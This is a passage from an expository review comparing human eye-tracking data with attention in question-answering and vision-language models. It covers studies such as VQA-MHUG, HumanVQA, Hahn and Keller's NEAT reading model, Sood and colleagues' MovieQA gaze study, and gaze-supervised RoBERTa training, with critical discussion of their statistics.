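VQA-MHUG averages the gaze of everyone who saw a question, including people who got it wrong. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, separated the gaze of people who answered correctly from that of people who answered incorrectly. Their 20 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read each question for as long as they needed, saw the image for three seconds and then answered aloud. There were 1,422 questions, and the objects relevant to each covered at most 4% of the image. Participants got 77.6% right, and 934 questions had both correct and incorrect answers.

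The questions came with annotations of the objects needed at each step. For example, "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?" involves the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. The researchers converted each attention map to z-scores, then averaged the scores inside the box around the relevant object. A score of 2 means that average attention inside the box was two standard deviations above the average for the picture.

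People who answered correctly had higher scores on every kind of step. They scored 4.17 on steps that involved reading off a property such as a color, while people who answered incorrectly scored 2.03. For comparisons between objects, the scores were 2.72 and 1.86. The two groups made about the same number of fixations, 10.1 and 10.3, and were almost equally drawn to the center, so they differed in which objects they looked at.

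Some of the gap may be statistical. Fewer people answered incorrectly, so their combined map contains fewer fixations and is more uneven. This raises the map's standard deviation and lowers the score even if the same share of fixations falls inside the box. People may also have looked around more because they didn't know the answer, rather than answering incorrectly because they looked in the wrong place.

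In the first second, both groups looked near the center of the image and mostly missed the relevant objects. In the next second, they looked at the objects needed for the early steps. In the last second, people who went on to answer correctly moved to the objects needed for the later steps, while the gaze of the others became less accurate. Models that compute several attention maps in succession didn't follow this order. From the start, their maps mostly favored the objects needed for the third or fourth step.

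Separating people who answered correctly from those who answered incorrectly also gives a more useful standard for models. The researchers tested several kinds of attention in an existing question-answering model. With ordinary soft attention over object boxes, the model scored 3.24 when reading off a property, better than the incorrect group but worse than the correct group. On six of the eight kinds of step, it scored below even the incorrect group. With a grid instead of boxes, it scored below 1 on all eight.

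Attention affected this model's answers. Replacing its attention weights with random ones reduced accuracy by 7.4%, and replacing them with weights on the annotated objects raised it by 8.0%. The annotations did not record gaze, so this is better evidence for attending to the right objects than for imitating where people look.

### How much of the gaze depends on the question

For 299 of the images, Chen and colleagues had gaze data for at least two questions. The fixation maps for two different questions about the same picture had a rank correlation of 0.709. The correlation was 0.678 in the first second and fell to 0.439 by the third. Where people look in three seconds is therefore mostly predictable from the picture alone, and the question has more influence later.

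This complicates the comparison with models. The correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 in VQA-MHUG come from different pictures and people, but a map with no information about the question might reach a similar level. Averaging over the whole viewing time also mixes early viewing, which hardly depends on the question, with later viewing, which does.

A similar problem occurs when networks describe pictures. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* compares networks on two tasks, describing a scene and saying what a person in it is paying attention to. Networks with a recurrent decoder reached 81 to 89% of the agreement between people, while those with a transformer decoder reached 47 to 74%. But the recurrent decoders changed their attention too little between tasks: their maps for the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people and only about 0.35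 for the transformers.

### Viewing time and current models

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the viewing time and the order of question and image separately. It used 960 questions from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two answer options. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they wanted. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it.

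In the main online experiment, with 100 participants, people who saw the question only after the picture answered 66.9% correctly after a glimpse and 75.8% when they viewed the picture at their own pace. With the question first, they answered 68.7% and 81.0% correctly. Seeing the question first added 5.2 percentage points when people could look around, but only 1.8 when they couldn't. This fits the idea that a question helps largely by guiding where people look. But people who get the question afterwards also have to remember the picture, which may explain part of the difference.

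The researchers gave the same questions to 20 vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Thirteen beat people who had only a glimpse, and six beat people who knew the question and had unlimited time. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, got 93.5% right. People's score of 81.0% may understate their ability, since the display had a fixed size and they couldn't zoom in on small details.

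Kang and colleagues also asked which viewing condition produced errors most like each model's. Six of the models were dual encoders, which turn the image into a vector before the question has any influence, so they are in a similar position to people who get the question afterwards. Five of these made errors most like those of people who glimpsed the image and then read the question, and the sixth was closest to people who read the question and then glimpsed the image. The other 14 models process the image and question together and generate an answer. Eight of these were closest to people who read the question first and had unlimited time with the image, and three to people who had unlimited time but read the question afterwards. The three least accurate were closest to people who glimpsed the image.

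Accuracy explains much of this. The dual encoders were all less accurate than the other models, and their errors overlapped with those of participants who only glimpsed the picture about as much as their low accuracy would predict. Nine of the 14 generative models resembled people who could search the picture more closely than accuracy and question difficulty predicted. But when the researchers matched pairs of models on accuracy, the generative model remained closest to people who saw the question first and had unlimited time in only 6 of 16 pairs.

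People and models that miss the same questions may still attend to different parts of the image. The study has limited gaze data, from webcam recordings of 20 people with an average calibration error of up to 4 degrees. The researchers compared these with attribution maps, which they made by covering random parts of the image and measuring the effect on the model's score for the correct answer. They compared only how spread out the maps were, not whether gaze and attribution fell on the same places. In a few examples, the generative models' maps were more concentrated, like the gaze of people who knew the question. But across 11 models, the spread didn't clearly separate the two types of model.

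Attribution also reveals cases where the picture hardly matters. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) blurred the whole image and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model, it fell by less than 30% on a quarter of the questions in one benchmark. They also found correct answers that depended on irrelevant parts of the picture. In such cases, we can learn little about how a model reached its answer by comparing its image attention with human gaze.

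Another approach is to ask a model where it would look. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models had to point out every location they would examine before deciding whether an object was present. The researchers compared these points, and points from a free-viewing condition, with the fixations of people who had searched or freely viewed the same images. For Qwen, agreement depended strongly on whether the model and the people had the same goal. This interaction accounted for much more of the variation than the model's goal alone. But the points are part of the model's output, so they may not match its attention weights.

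## News stories: a model that learns which words to skip

A network that receives a whole text or picture can only weight its parts differently. Readers also choose which words to look at, and they skip a third or more of them. *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention* (Hahn and Keller, 2016) presents NEAT (Neural Attention Tradeoff), a network that goes through a text one word at a time and either fixates or skips each word. It learns which words to skip without eye-tracking data.

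NEAT implements an economy-of-attention hypothesis, which holds that people try to do well at their reading task while fixating as few words as possible. If so, they should skip different words when the task changes. Hahn and Keller tested this on people who read news stories with and without a question preview. They presented the work in a 2017 conference talk, *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention*, and later published it in the journal Cognition as *Modeling task effects in human reading with neural network-based attention* (2023).

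### A price for each fixation

NEAT has three parts. A recurrent reading network summarizes the text, and an attention module decides which words that network receives. A task module then works from the final summary. In the 2016 version, the task is to memorize the text, so this module tries to reproduce it word for word, including the words NEAT skipped.

The attention module computes a probability of fixating each word from the word itself, the summary so far, and the probability that the reading network assigned to the word. It then makes a random draw with that probability to decide whether to fixate or skip the word. The reading network receives the word if it is fixated, and otherwise receives a placeholder that contains no information about it. The module has access to a word before deciding whether to fixate it, much as people can often identify the next word from the edge of their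 vision and then skip it.

Training minimizes the average of

L + α·n

where n is the number of fixated words and α is the price of a fixation. The loss L adds up how badly the reading network predicted each next word and how badly the task module reproduced the text. Hahn and Keller set α to 5. Suppose that fixating "1932" in the bridge sentence lowers the loss by 8, and fixating "in" lowers it by 1. The date is then worth a fixation and "in" is not. With a higher price, NEAT would skip more words. The hypothesis doesn't say what the price should be, so the total number of skipped words is a weaker test of it than which words NEAT skips.

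### Training a yes-or-no choice

Most attention in neural networks is soft, meaning the weights can take any value between zero and one. If a weight rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the output changes slightly, and gradient descent can adjust the weight based on whether that change helped. NEAT's attention is hard, meaning the reading network either gets a word or doesn't, so there is no slight change to measure.

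Hahn and Keller therefore trained the attention module with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. NEAT samples a series of fixations and skips for a stretch of 50 words and adds up the total cost, L + α·n. If the cost is lower than expected, the method makes the sampled choices more probable, and if it is higher, less probable. In symbols, it moves the module's parameters against

(L + α·n − U) · ∂ log P(choices)

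where U is the expected cost, which a small additional network learns to estimate. For example, if NEAT fixates "1932" and ends up with a cost of 90 instead of an expected 100, it becomes more likely to fixate such words. The other choices in the same stretch also affected the cost, so a single sample is unreliable, but the errors tend to cancel out over many texts. A further term in the objective discourages the module from becoming too certain of its choices.

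The researchers trained the other two parts first, hiding words at random so that the networks would learn to handle missing words. They then froze these parts and trained only the attention module. REINFORCE is the more common way to train networks that skip words, according to *Neural Speed Reading with Structural-Jump-LSTM* (2019). Some networks instead use a Gumbel softmax, which is a smooth approximation of the choice, or a straight-through estimator, which makes a hard choice but computes the gradient as if the choice were smooth.

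### Ordinary reading first

Hahn and Keller trained the 2016 version on about 195,000 articles from the Daily Mail. They tested it on the Dundee corpus, which has eye-tracking data from ten people who read 20 texts from the Independent. For every word, they predicted whether a given person would fixate it:

| Prediction from | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice at the human fixation rate | 52.6% |
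| NEAT | 63.7% |
| Surprisal, computed from all the words | 64.1% |
| Word frequency | 67.9% |
| Word length | 68.4% |
| Another reader | 69.5% |
| Best model trained on eye-tracking data | 69.9% |

NEAT predicted fixations clearly better than random choice, but predicting a fixation on every word above a certain length worked better still, and almost as well as using another reader's fixations. NEAT learned to skip short and frequent words because of its objective, without being given the fact that people do this. The hypothesis therefore offers a reason for these habits, even though it doesn't predict them more accurately than a simple rule.

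People are less likely to fixate a word if they have just fixated the one before, and NEAT also reproduced this pattern more closely than the rule based on word frequency. After fixating a word, people fixated the next one at 0.85 times their overall fixation rate. The ratio was 0.81 for NEAT and 0.91 for the word-frequency rule.

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to give NEAT's other parts the words that people fixated. Hahn and Keller did this and measured the results by perplexity, which is 1 when a network is certain of every word and right. For reproducing the text, the perplexity was 4.5 with NEAT's own choices and 56 with random ones. With people's fixations it was 31 or 39, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the eye-tracking data, and choosing words by frequency also gave 39. By this measure, people choose words much less efficiently than NEAT does. But the comparison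 favors NEAT, because its attention module had learned which words are most useful to this particular reading network, and because people don't usually read a newspaper in order to reproduce its text.

Which words NEAT skipped mattered little for predicting how long people looked at the words they fixated. Surprisal computed only from the words NEAT fixated improved a regression on gaze duration by 867 units of deviance, a standard measure of fit. The improvement was 832 with random skipping and 980 with no skipping.

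### The experiment with news stories

Twenty people read 20 newspaper articles and answered a multiple-choice question about each. Ten saw the question before the article, and the other ten saw it only afterwards. The articles and questions came from a large collection that DeepMind made for training neural networks. One question was a sentence about a random sample from a store that tested positive for Listeria monocytogenes, with the name of the state missing. The options, shown after the article, were Michigan, Washington, Ohio and Georgia.

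| Measure | Without preview | With preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of words fixated | 50% | 34% |
| First fixation on a word | 221 ms | 195 ms |
| Gaze duration | 261 ms | 211 ms |
| Reading time | 338 ms | 263 ms |
| Regression path | 464 ms | 363 ms |
| Correct answers | 70% | 89% |

The regression path is the time from first reaching a word to first moving past it, including any return to earlier text.

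People who previewed the question fixated about a third fewer words and spent 22% less time on each. If the averages cover only fixated words, as their size suggests, the time per word of text fell by almost half, from about 169 to 89 milliseconds. In OneStop, the preview saved only about a fifth of the time. Looking for a missing name may allow more skipping than answering the OneStop questions. But with ten people in each group, one group may also have happened to contain faster readers.

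This is less of a problem for comparisons between words in the same texts. Hahn and Keller used a regression to find out which words the preview affected most:

- **The correct answer.** People with a preview slowed down more on words from the correct answer. The effect was strong for reading time, but for gaze duration the coefficient was less than a fifth as large and not significant. Most of the extra time therefore seems to come from returning to the answer after having first passed it.
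- **Names.** Both groups spent longer on names, but the additional time was greater without a preview. This makes sense if readers expect a question about one of the names but don't know which.
- **Unexpected words.** Surprisal had a larger effect on reading time without a preview.
- **Position.** People with a preview slowed down in the middle of the article, where they were most likely to find the answer.

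Words that also appeared in the question made no significant difference in either group.

### How much of the difference NEAT reproduces

For question answering, Hahn and Keller replaced the task module with one that chooses an answer, and trained NEAT on about 380,000 pairs of CNN articles and questions. The objective became

−log P(answer) + α·(n/N)

where N is the number of words in the article, so NEAT now pays for the share of words it fixates. They trained one version for each condition. In the preview version, the attention module receives the question and can use it to decide what to skip. In the other version, only the task module gets the question. The two versions otherwise have the same design, so any difference in what they skip should come from knowing the question in advance, apart from chance differences in training.

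NEAT's fixation probabilities improved predictions of both gaze duration and skipping, even when the regression already included surprisal, word length, position, and whether the word was a name, a function word such as "the", or part of the question or answer. In both cases, the coefficient for NEAT's probabilities was at least 16 times its standard error. NEAT's attention therefore contains information about reading that these simpler properties don't.

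The list of predictors leaves out word frequency, which predicted skipping better than NEAT in the Dundee corpus and had a correlation of −0.76 with NEAT's fixation probabilities there. Some of the improvement could therefore come from frequent words that both groups skipped, regardless of the question. The talk illustrates the difference between the conditions with heatmaps of the Listeria article but gives no overall figure. Hahn and Keller (2018), in a paper with the same title as the talk, state that NEAT captures the results of the experiment. A stricter test would use the version of NEAT without a preview to predict the fixations of people who had one. If its predictions were as good as those of the version with a preview, the question would explain little of the match between NEAT and human readers.

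Including the task in a model's objective has an advantage over models such as E-Z Reader, which describe how people recognize words regardless of why they are reading. The newer model in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* similarly uses a reward function, which researchers could change to represent a different reading task.

### Choosing to look and weighting what is there

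NEAT's attention determines whether each word enters the reading network or is skipped. A transformer, by contrast, computes attention weights over words it has already received. Even if one head gives a word almost no weight, other heads can use it, and its content can reach the answer through the vectors of neighboring words.

Hahn and Keller based NEAT's question-answering module on the Attentive Reader, a network with soft attention, so the system has two kinds of attention. Only its selection of which words to read resembles eye movement. The soft attention weights the selected words once the question is available.

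NEAT is easier to compare with people because it produces one fixation probability per word, so researchers don't have to choose among heads and layers or add up the weights of word pieces. Unlike softmax weights, these probabilities don't have to sum to one, so NEAT can fixate fewer words overall when it is given the question, as people do.

It is also easier to identify the words the task module could have used, but knowing them doesn't fully explain the answer. With a preview, the attention module receives the question and every word of the article. Because each fixation is penalized, it could learn to find the answer itself and pass on little else. The pattern of skips would then show what NEAT found without showing how it found it. The placeholders can also carry information, because they signal to the reading network that the attention module classed a word as unnecessary.

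This approach has considerable drawbacks. Training is more complicated than with soft attention, and skipping loses information. When predicting the next word, the 2016 version had a perplexity of 180 with skipping and 107 when it saw every word. NEAT also goes through a text only once and can't return to a word, but returning to the answer probably produced the clearest effect of the preview on people's reading times. A transformer doesn't move back through a text either, but each layer can draw on any word again.

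The attention module also gets a clearer view of the next word than people do. *Modeling Fixation Behavior in Reading with Character-level Neural Attention* (Yan, Hahn and Keller, 2022) presents a more realistic version. It receives only the next four characters in full, and beyond those only the positions of the spaces. It then selects how many characters to jump. On the Dundee corpus, its predicted fixations were closer to people's than E-Z Reader's were. But it, too, only moves forward, and its task is to recognize words rather than answer questions.

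### Questions that ask for a name

The answer to each of these news questions is a named entity, such as a person, place or organization, so readers who preview the question can ignore most other words from the start. They can often also find the answer by matching words in the question to words in the article. For example, the Listeria article says, in almost the same words as the question, that a "random sample collected at a Michigan store" tested positive for the bacterium. Someone who finds that sentence can answer without understanding the rest of the article, or even knowing what Listeria is.

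Such questions make the effect of a task easy to see, but answering them is closer to searching a text than to understanding it. A network that learned to read only names near words from the question might do well, but we would learn little from it about how people read when they have to combine several sentences or draw an inference. Later experiments tested previews with more general questions. Zou and colleagues, who studied whether transformers' attention also reflects the demands of the task, chose questions that simple word matching can't answer.

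## Movie plots and long web answers: the direct comparisons of 2020

NEAT either fixates a word or skips it, but most question-answering networks spread attention weights over every word they receive. In 2020, two groups compared such weights with people's eye movements. Sood and colleagues, who used summaries of movie plots, were by their own account the first to do this for reading comprehension. They found that two older kinds of network had more human-like attention on the texts where the networks answered correctly. XLNet, the transformer in their study, was more accurate than either but showed no clear relationship between human-like attention and correct answers. Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues (2020), in *Do People and Neural Nets Pay Attention to the Same Words*, studied questions that call for longer answers, and their result was more favorable to transformers.

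### Thirty-two plots with about five readers each

The plots came from MovieQA, which has almost 15,000 questions about 408 films. Sood's team selected 32 texts of 200 to 250 words, with one question each, and recorded the gaze of 23 native English speakers with a head-mounted tracker that took 600 samples a second. They call the dataset MQA-RC.

They selected the texts by how well existing networks had done on them. Most of the networks had answered incorrectly on 16 of the texts and correctly on the other 16. Some of the networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks built to retain information over long stretches of text. The others were CNNs (convolutional neural networks), which combine each word with its neighbors through a sliding window.

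Eighteen people read the hard texts. For about a third of the texts, each person answered ordinary multiple-choice questions with the text in view. They wrote their own answers for another third and answered from memory for the rest. The comparison with the networks uses only the ordinary multiple-choice readings. Five other people read all 16 easy texts, with multiple choice only. To balance the hard and easy sets, the researchers randomly dropped three of the 18 people, which left about five readers per text and 160 readings.

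People were not consistently more accurate on the texts that were easier for the LSTMs and CNNs, although the researchers had expected those texts to be easier for people too. The three groups of readers answered 93%, 100% and 100% of the questions correctly on the hard texts, and people answered 95% correctly on the easy texts.

It is not entirely clear how the researchers turned gaze into numbers. They describe counting how often gaze fell on each word, but a caption identifies fixation duration as the human attention weight. The two measures are equivalent if the researchers counted the eye tracker's samples, but not if they counted fixations. In an excerpt from their data, one reader looked at "women" for nearly as long as "period" (950 and 1,072 milliseconds), but fixated "women" once and "period" five times.

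The dataset also marks which names and pronouns refer to the same character. People looked longer at the names than at the pronouns, and Sood and colleagues infer that people resolve pronouns easily. This may be right, but pronouns are short and frequent, and readers spend less time on such words anyway.

### One weight per word from three architectures

The LSTMs and CNNs were reimplementations of networks from a 2018 paper by Matthias Blohm and colleagues. They compare the plot with the question and with each of the five possible answers, then combine the comparisons into a confidence score for each answer. If P contains the vectors of the plot's words, and X those of the words in the question or in one answer, the word stage of attention computes

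G = softmax(XᵀP) and H = XG

XᵀP holds the dot product of every word in X with every word in the plot. The softmax turns these into weights, and H then gives each plot word a weighted mix of the words in X for the network to compare it with. G therefore has one weight per pair of words, and getting one weight per plot word takes another step, which the researchers don't describe. They also don't specify whether they used the weights for the question, the correct answer or the answer the network chose. The choice could matter a lot on questions the network got wrong.

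XLNet has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The researchers fine-tuned it on MovieQA, giving it the plot and question with one possible answer at a time. They scored each token by the largest value in its vector of last-layer weights. They chose the last layer because they considered it the nearest equivalent to the attention in the LSTMs and CNNs, which those models compute last.

They don't explain how they combined the 16 heads, or whether a token's vector holds the weights it assigns or the weights it receives. If it holds the weights the token assigns, the maximum measures how much of its weight the token gives to a single other token. For example, readers usually spend little time on "the", but it would score 0.9 if it gave 90% of its weight to the noun after it, even if no other token gave "the" any weight.

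### What the correlations mean

Sood and colleagues kept the nine best models of each kind. For every text, they averaged the readers' attention distributions, averaged the nine models' weights, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. They then correlated the 32 divergences with the number of models, out of nine, that had answered correctly:

| Architecture | Validation accuracy, by majority vote | Spearman correlation of divergence with correct models | p-value |
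| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 | < 0.001 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 | < 0.001 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 | 0.381 |

A higher divergence means less human-like attention, so a negative correlation means that more human-like attention tended to accompany correct answers. The LSTMs' attention was usually closer to the readers' on texts that most of the nine got right than on texts that most got wrong.

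The researchers concluded that different architectures learn different attention strategies, and that similarity to human attention doesn't guarantee the best performance. They advise against forcing every type of model to imitate human attention. This advice is reasonable, but the contrast between −0.73 and −0.16 supports it less strongly than it appears to.

### XLNet made too few errors

XLNet answered nearly every question correctly, which leaves very little variation for its attention to explain. The researchers write in one sentence that most XLNet models answered the questions correctly, and in the next that all nine always did. The second statement can't be literally true, because the paper reports a correlation of −0.16, and the correlation would be undefined if every text had a score of nine.

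Having few errors also limits how strong the correlation can be. If the XLNet models made errors on only three of the 32 texts, roughly what an accuracy of 91% suggests, the correlation would be only about −0.51 even if those three texts had the highest divergences. With errors on two texts, it could be no stronger than −0.42, which would not be significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01. In either case, the correlation could not be as strong as the LSTMs', however human-like XLNet's attention was on the questions it got right.

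The sample is also small. With 32 texts, a result of −0.16 is compatible with true correlations from about −0.5 to 0.2, so it is not evidence that XLNet's accuracy is unrelated to how human-like its attention is. The researchers mention that they selected the texts by the performance of LSTMs and CNNs. A fairer test would include enough texts on which many of the XLNet models fail.

### Hard and easy texts had different readers

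For the LSTMs and CNNs, the selection of texts has the opposite effect and tends to make correlations stronger. Networks with an accuracy of about 83% fail on roughly one question in six, but half of the questions in this sample are ones that most of the networks failed. The number of models that answer correctly therefore varies much more from question to question than it would in a random sample.

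A difference between the two halves could also produce most of the correlation by itself. If every easy text had a lower divergence than every hard one, and all nine LSTMs were right on the easy texts and wrong on the hard ones, the correlation would be −0.87, even though accuracy wouldn't vary with similarity within either half. So we can't tell from −0.73 whether the LSTMs did better on hard texts when their attention was more human-like.

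The two halves also had different readers. Those who read the easy texts answered only multiple-choice questions, while those who read the hard texts had to remember other texts in the experiment or answer questions about them in their own words, which may have made them read more thoroughly throughout. Any such difference in reading changes the divergence even if the networks' attention stays the same. The small number of readers makes this worse, since one person with unusual habits contributes about a fifth of the human data for a text, and in the easy half that person affects all 16 texts.

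The XLNet results could help separate these explanations, because Sood and colleagues compared XLNet with the same people on the same texts. If XLNet's divergence was also higher on the texts that the LSTMs failed on, the cause probably lies in the texts or the readers rather than in the LSTMs. They plot the values needed for this check but don't report the correlation.

Text difficulty could also affect the readers and the networks separately. If a question requires an inference from several sentences, people may go back to those sentences, which makes their reading times more uneven. The LSTMs' word weights are spread widely over the text, so they would diverge more from the human reading times. The LSTMs may also answer incorrectly because they are bad at the inference, in which case less human-like attention would accompany the errors without causing them.

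It would be more informative to compare each model's weights with its own answer, because averaging the weights of all nine models mixes those that were right with those that were wrong. Analyzing the models separately would give 288 pairs of weights and answers for each architecture, from nine models and 32 texts. If five LSTMs answered correctly on a text and four answered incorrectly, one could check whether the five had more human-like attention. The text, question and readers would be the same for all nine models, so they couldn't explain a difference between the two groups.

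### How much closer the LSTMs were

Sood and colleagues also compared the average divergence of the three architectures, which was close to 0.02 for each. The LSTMs' average was 0.003 lower than XLNet's, a small but significant difference (p < 0.01). The CNNs' average was between the two and didn't differ significantly from either. By this measure, the LSTMs had more human-like attention than XLNet, even though they were less accurate.

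The comparison makes the LSTMs and CNNs look more human-like than their full attention is, because it leaves out the sentence stage and uses only the word weights, which are widely spread, as people's reading time is. For example, if people spent equal time on each of a text's ten sentences, and the sentence stage gave one of them 95% of the weight and divided the rest evenly, including that stage would give a divergence of about 2.4 nats. This would be true even if the word weights within each sentence matched the readers' perfectly.

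A divergence of 0.02 is also hard to interpret. When two distributions are close, KL divergence is roughly half the average squared relative difference between them. At 0.02 nats, a network's weight for a typical word would be within about 20% of the readers' share. Two groups of five people probably wouldn't match each other that well, since people skip about a third of the words and not always the same ones. The published values may therefore be on some other scale. The paper doesn't report baselines such as the divergence for perfectly even attention, for word length, or between two halves of the readers, which would have made the values easier to interpret.

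If XLNet's attention really is less human-like, the cause may be its pre-training on large collections of text, or the different method the researchers used to get its weights, rather than its architecture. They propose comparing XLNet with other pre-trained models, such as BERT, to find out whether pre-training or architecture matters more. *Through the Looking Glass*, a review of eye tracking as a benchmark for language models, notes that the match between attention and gaze varies across architectures and layers.

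### Questions that need longer answers

Bolotova and colleagues used eye tracking to study how to evaluate answers to non-factoid questions such as "Why does bread go stale?", which ask for something like an explanation or advice instead of a name or date. According to Zou and colleagues' summary of the study, the attention weights in a transformer's last layer correlated better with people's reading times than basic measures of word frequency did.

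If attention weights predict human reading attention better than word frequency does, they probably contain some information about reading beyond how common the words are. That information need not be about the question, since word length could account for some of the advantage.

Zou and colleagues treat this finding as conflicting with the one on movie plots. They cite Sood and colleagues as finding no meaningful correlation between transformers' attention weights and reading times. But the −0.16 that Sood and colleagues report is the correlation between the divergence on each text and the number of models that answered correctly. Their paper gives no correlation between XLNet's weights and the reading times of individual words.

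Both findings could be true of the same model. Suppose a transformer's attention weights correlate at 0.5 with human reading times on every text, while word frequency correlates at only 0.3. The transformer does better than the word-frequency baseline, but its similarity to human attention is unrelated to its accuracy, because that similarity is the same on the texts it gets right and the texts it gets wrong.

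There may still be a real disagreement about how well last-layer attention matches reading times. Zou and colleagues suggest that the match is unreliable because the last layer mostly reflects the task, and the task only weakly affects how long native speakers look at each word.

### Similarity and accuracy

In the movie study, the most accurate of the three architectures had the least human-like attention, but the LSTMs and CNNs were more often right on texts where their attention was more human-like. The grid model in VQA-MHUG showed both patterns for attention to images.

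These patterns are compatible because architectures differ in much more than their attention. A model with more pre-training may answer more questions correctly regardless of its attention weights, while each model may still make more errors when it gives little weight to the relevant words. Three architectures are also far too few to establish a trend, as are the five models in VQA-MHUG.

The experiments with exam passages by Zou and colleagues provide further evidence that one model can answer more accurately than another even though its attention is less similar to human reading. The Stanford Attentive Reader answered 47.6% of the questions correctly, against about 37% for transformers that had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. Yet the transformers' weights predicted reading times much better, with a correlation of around 0.5 instead of 0.1. Part of this gap comes from the method, since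 a regression could combine 144 weights per word for the transformers but had only one for the Attentive Reader. Fine-tuning raised the transformers' accuracy to 73%, but it improved predictions of reading times only for questions about details, not for questions about the whole passage.

Zou and colleagues point out that different models may solve the same problem with different algorithms, only some of which lead to human-like attention. If so, a model could become more accurate while its attention became less like a reader's. Even where accuracy and human-like attention are correlated, as they were for the LSTMs, we can't tell from the correlation whether making a model's attention more human-like would improve its answers. To find out, researchers have to change the attention and measure the effect on accuracy.

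## Training question-answering models to imitate gaze

One way to make a question-answering model more human-like is to train it on people's eye movements. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, tried this on a transformer, using newspaper paragraphs. The model answered slightly more questions correctly, but training it on signals that involved no eye tracking helped almost as much. Gains in later question-answering experiments have also been small or uncertain.

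### Reading with a question in mind

Malmaud's team tracked the eyes of 269 people reading the 162 paragraphs of OneStopQA, the texts and questions behind the OneStop dataset. Each paragraph has an original and a simplified version, with three multiple-choice questions that fit both, making 972 combinations of question and text. Each person read a third of the articles, either with or without previewing the questions. An average of about 7.5 people in each group read each combination, and the researchers used only the eye movements of those who answered correctly.

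The three wrong answers have fixed roles. One is a plausible misreading of the critical span, the part of the paragraph that a reader needs to answer the question. Another draws on a different part of the paragraph, and the third has no support in the text. Finding the critical span is therefore not enough to answer correctly, whereas it often was enough in Hahn and Keller's news stories.

People with a preview spent significantly longer on words inside the critical span than on words outside it, while people without one spent slightly less time on the words inside. Both groups read the same words, so word length and frequency can't explain the reversal.

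### Reading time as a second output

The researchers used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in its Base and Large sizes. Like the transformers that Zou and colleagues tested, the model scores each of the four possible answers separately. The usual question-answering loss is then L_QA = −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

To teach the model about gaze, they added a small layer that turns the final vector of every word in the paragraph into a number. A softmax converts these numbers into shares, and the model's prediction for a word is its average share over the four answers. The target, RT(w), is word w's share of a person's reading time on the paragraph, averaged over readers. The gaze loss is

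L_gaze = −Σ_w RT(w) log RT_pred(w)

The cross-entropy loss is smallest when the predicted shares match the real ones. Lowering it has the same effect as lowering the KL divergence from readers to model, because the two differ only by the entropy of the human distribution, which training can't change. For the readers of the bridge sentence, a perfect prediction would have a loss of 1.45 nats, and model A's weights would have a loss of 1.52 nats.

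The total loss is a weighted average of the two:

L = (1 − α) L_QA + α L_gaze

The model learns only to answer when α = 0 and only to predict reading times when α = 1. Malmaud and colleagues tried six values from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of articles, which was most often between 0.2 and 0.4.

Neither part of the loss includes attention weights. Training may change these weights, but the loss doesn't reward them for matching people's reading times. The model could predict long reading times for the critical span even if none of its attention heads showed a similar pattern. The researchers preferred this design because eye movements are part of a reader's outward behavior, and they left the model's attention for later work. Their experiment tests whether learning about human reading improves a model's answers, but it doesn't directly test whether human-like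 attention improves them.

### How much of the improvement came from gaze

To isolate the effect of gaze, the researchers replaced the preview reading times with other targets. One target, which requires no human data, was the similarity between RoBERTa's vector for each word and its vector for the question. The table gives percent accuracy on OneStopQA, averaged over three runs. The last two columns are for models first trained on RACE, the large collection of exam questions.

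| Extra target | Base | Large | Base, after RACE | Large, after RACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.9 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| Similarity to the question | 54.7 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 87.3 |
| Reading times for unrelated articles | 55.9 | 78.2 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| Reading times without preview | 54.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 87.0 |
| Critical span | 54.7 | 80.7 | 70.1 | 86.5 |
| Reading times with preview | 57.1 | 80.5 | 73.1 | 88.0 |

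For the Large model after training on RACE, predicting preview reading times raised accuracy from 85.9% to 88.0%. Predicting similarity to the question raised it to 87.3%, a difference of about seven of the 972 combinations. Predicting preview reading times gave the best result in three of the four columns and the second best in the other, but its gains over the strongest alternatives were not statistically significant.

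Without RACE, the Large model went from 62.9% to at least 78% with any of the extra targets, even reading times for the unrelated articles of the Dundee corpus. An extra target of almost any kind may stabilize the training of a large model on only 18 articles. Part of the gain may also come from the choice of α. With an extra target, the researchers could pick the best of six values, so they had several chances to avoid a bad training run. They had no such choice for the model trained only to answer.

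Comparing the two groups of readers is cleaner, because they read the same paragraphs under the same conditions apart from the preview. Gaze from the preview group did better in all four columns, by 2.4, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.0 points. This is consistent with the useful part of the signal being how people read for a purpose, but the four comparisons share their test questions, so they aren't independent confirmations. After training on both collections, the Large model scored 83.0% on RACE with either kind of gaze and 82.9% with neither.

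Preview gaze also did better than the critical spans in three of the four columns. Malmaud and colleagues suggest that gaze contains finer detail, such as which words within the span are most informative. The way they built the span target may be a simpler explanation. They gave words inside the span a value of 1 and all others 0, then applied a softmax, which gives a word inside the span only about 2.7 times the weight of one outside. With a 32-word span in a 109-word paragraph, 47% of the target's weight would fall outside the span. The target is therefore much less focused than the reader they say it represents, who looks only at the span, and a sharper version might have worked better.

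### Adding gaze to the attention scores

Zhang and Hollenstein (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Features Masking Transformer Attention in Question-Answering Tasks*, changed the attention itself. They added a number m_i, derived from how long people looked at token i, to the attention score before the softmax:

a_i = softmax(q·k_i/√d + m_i)

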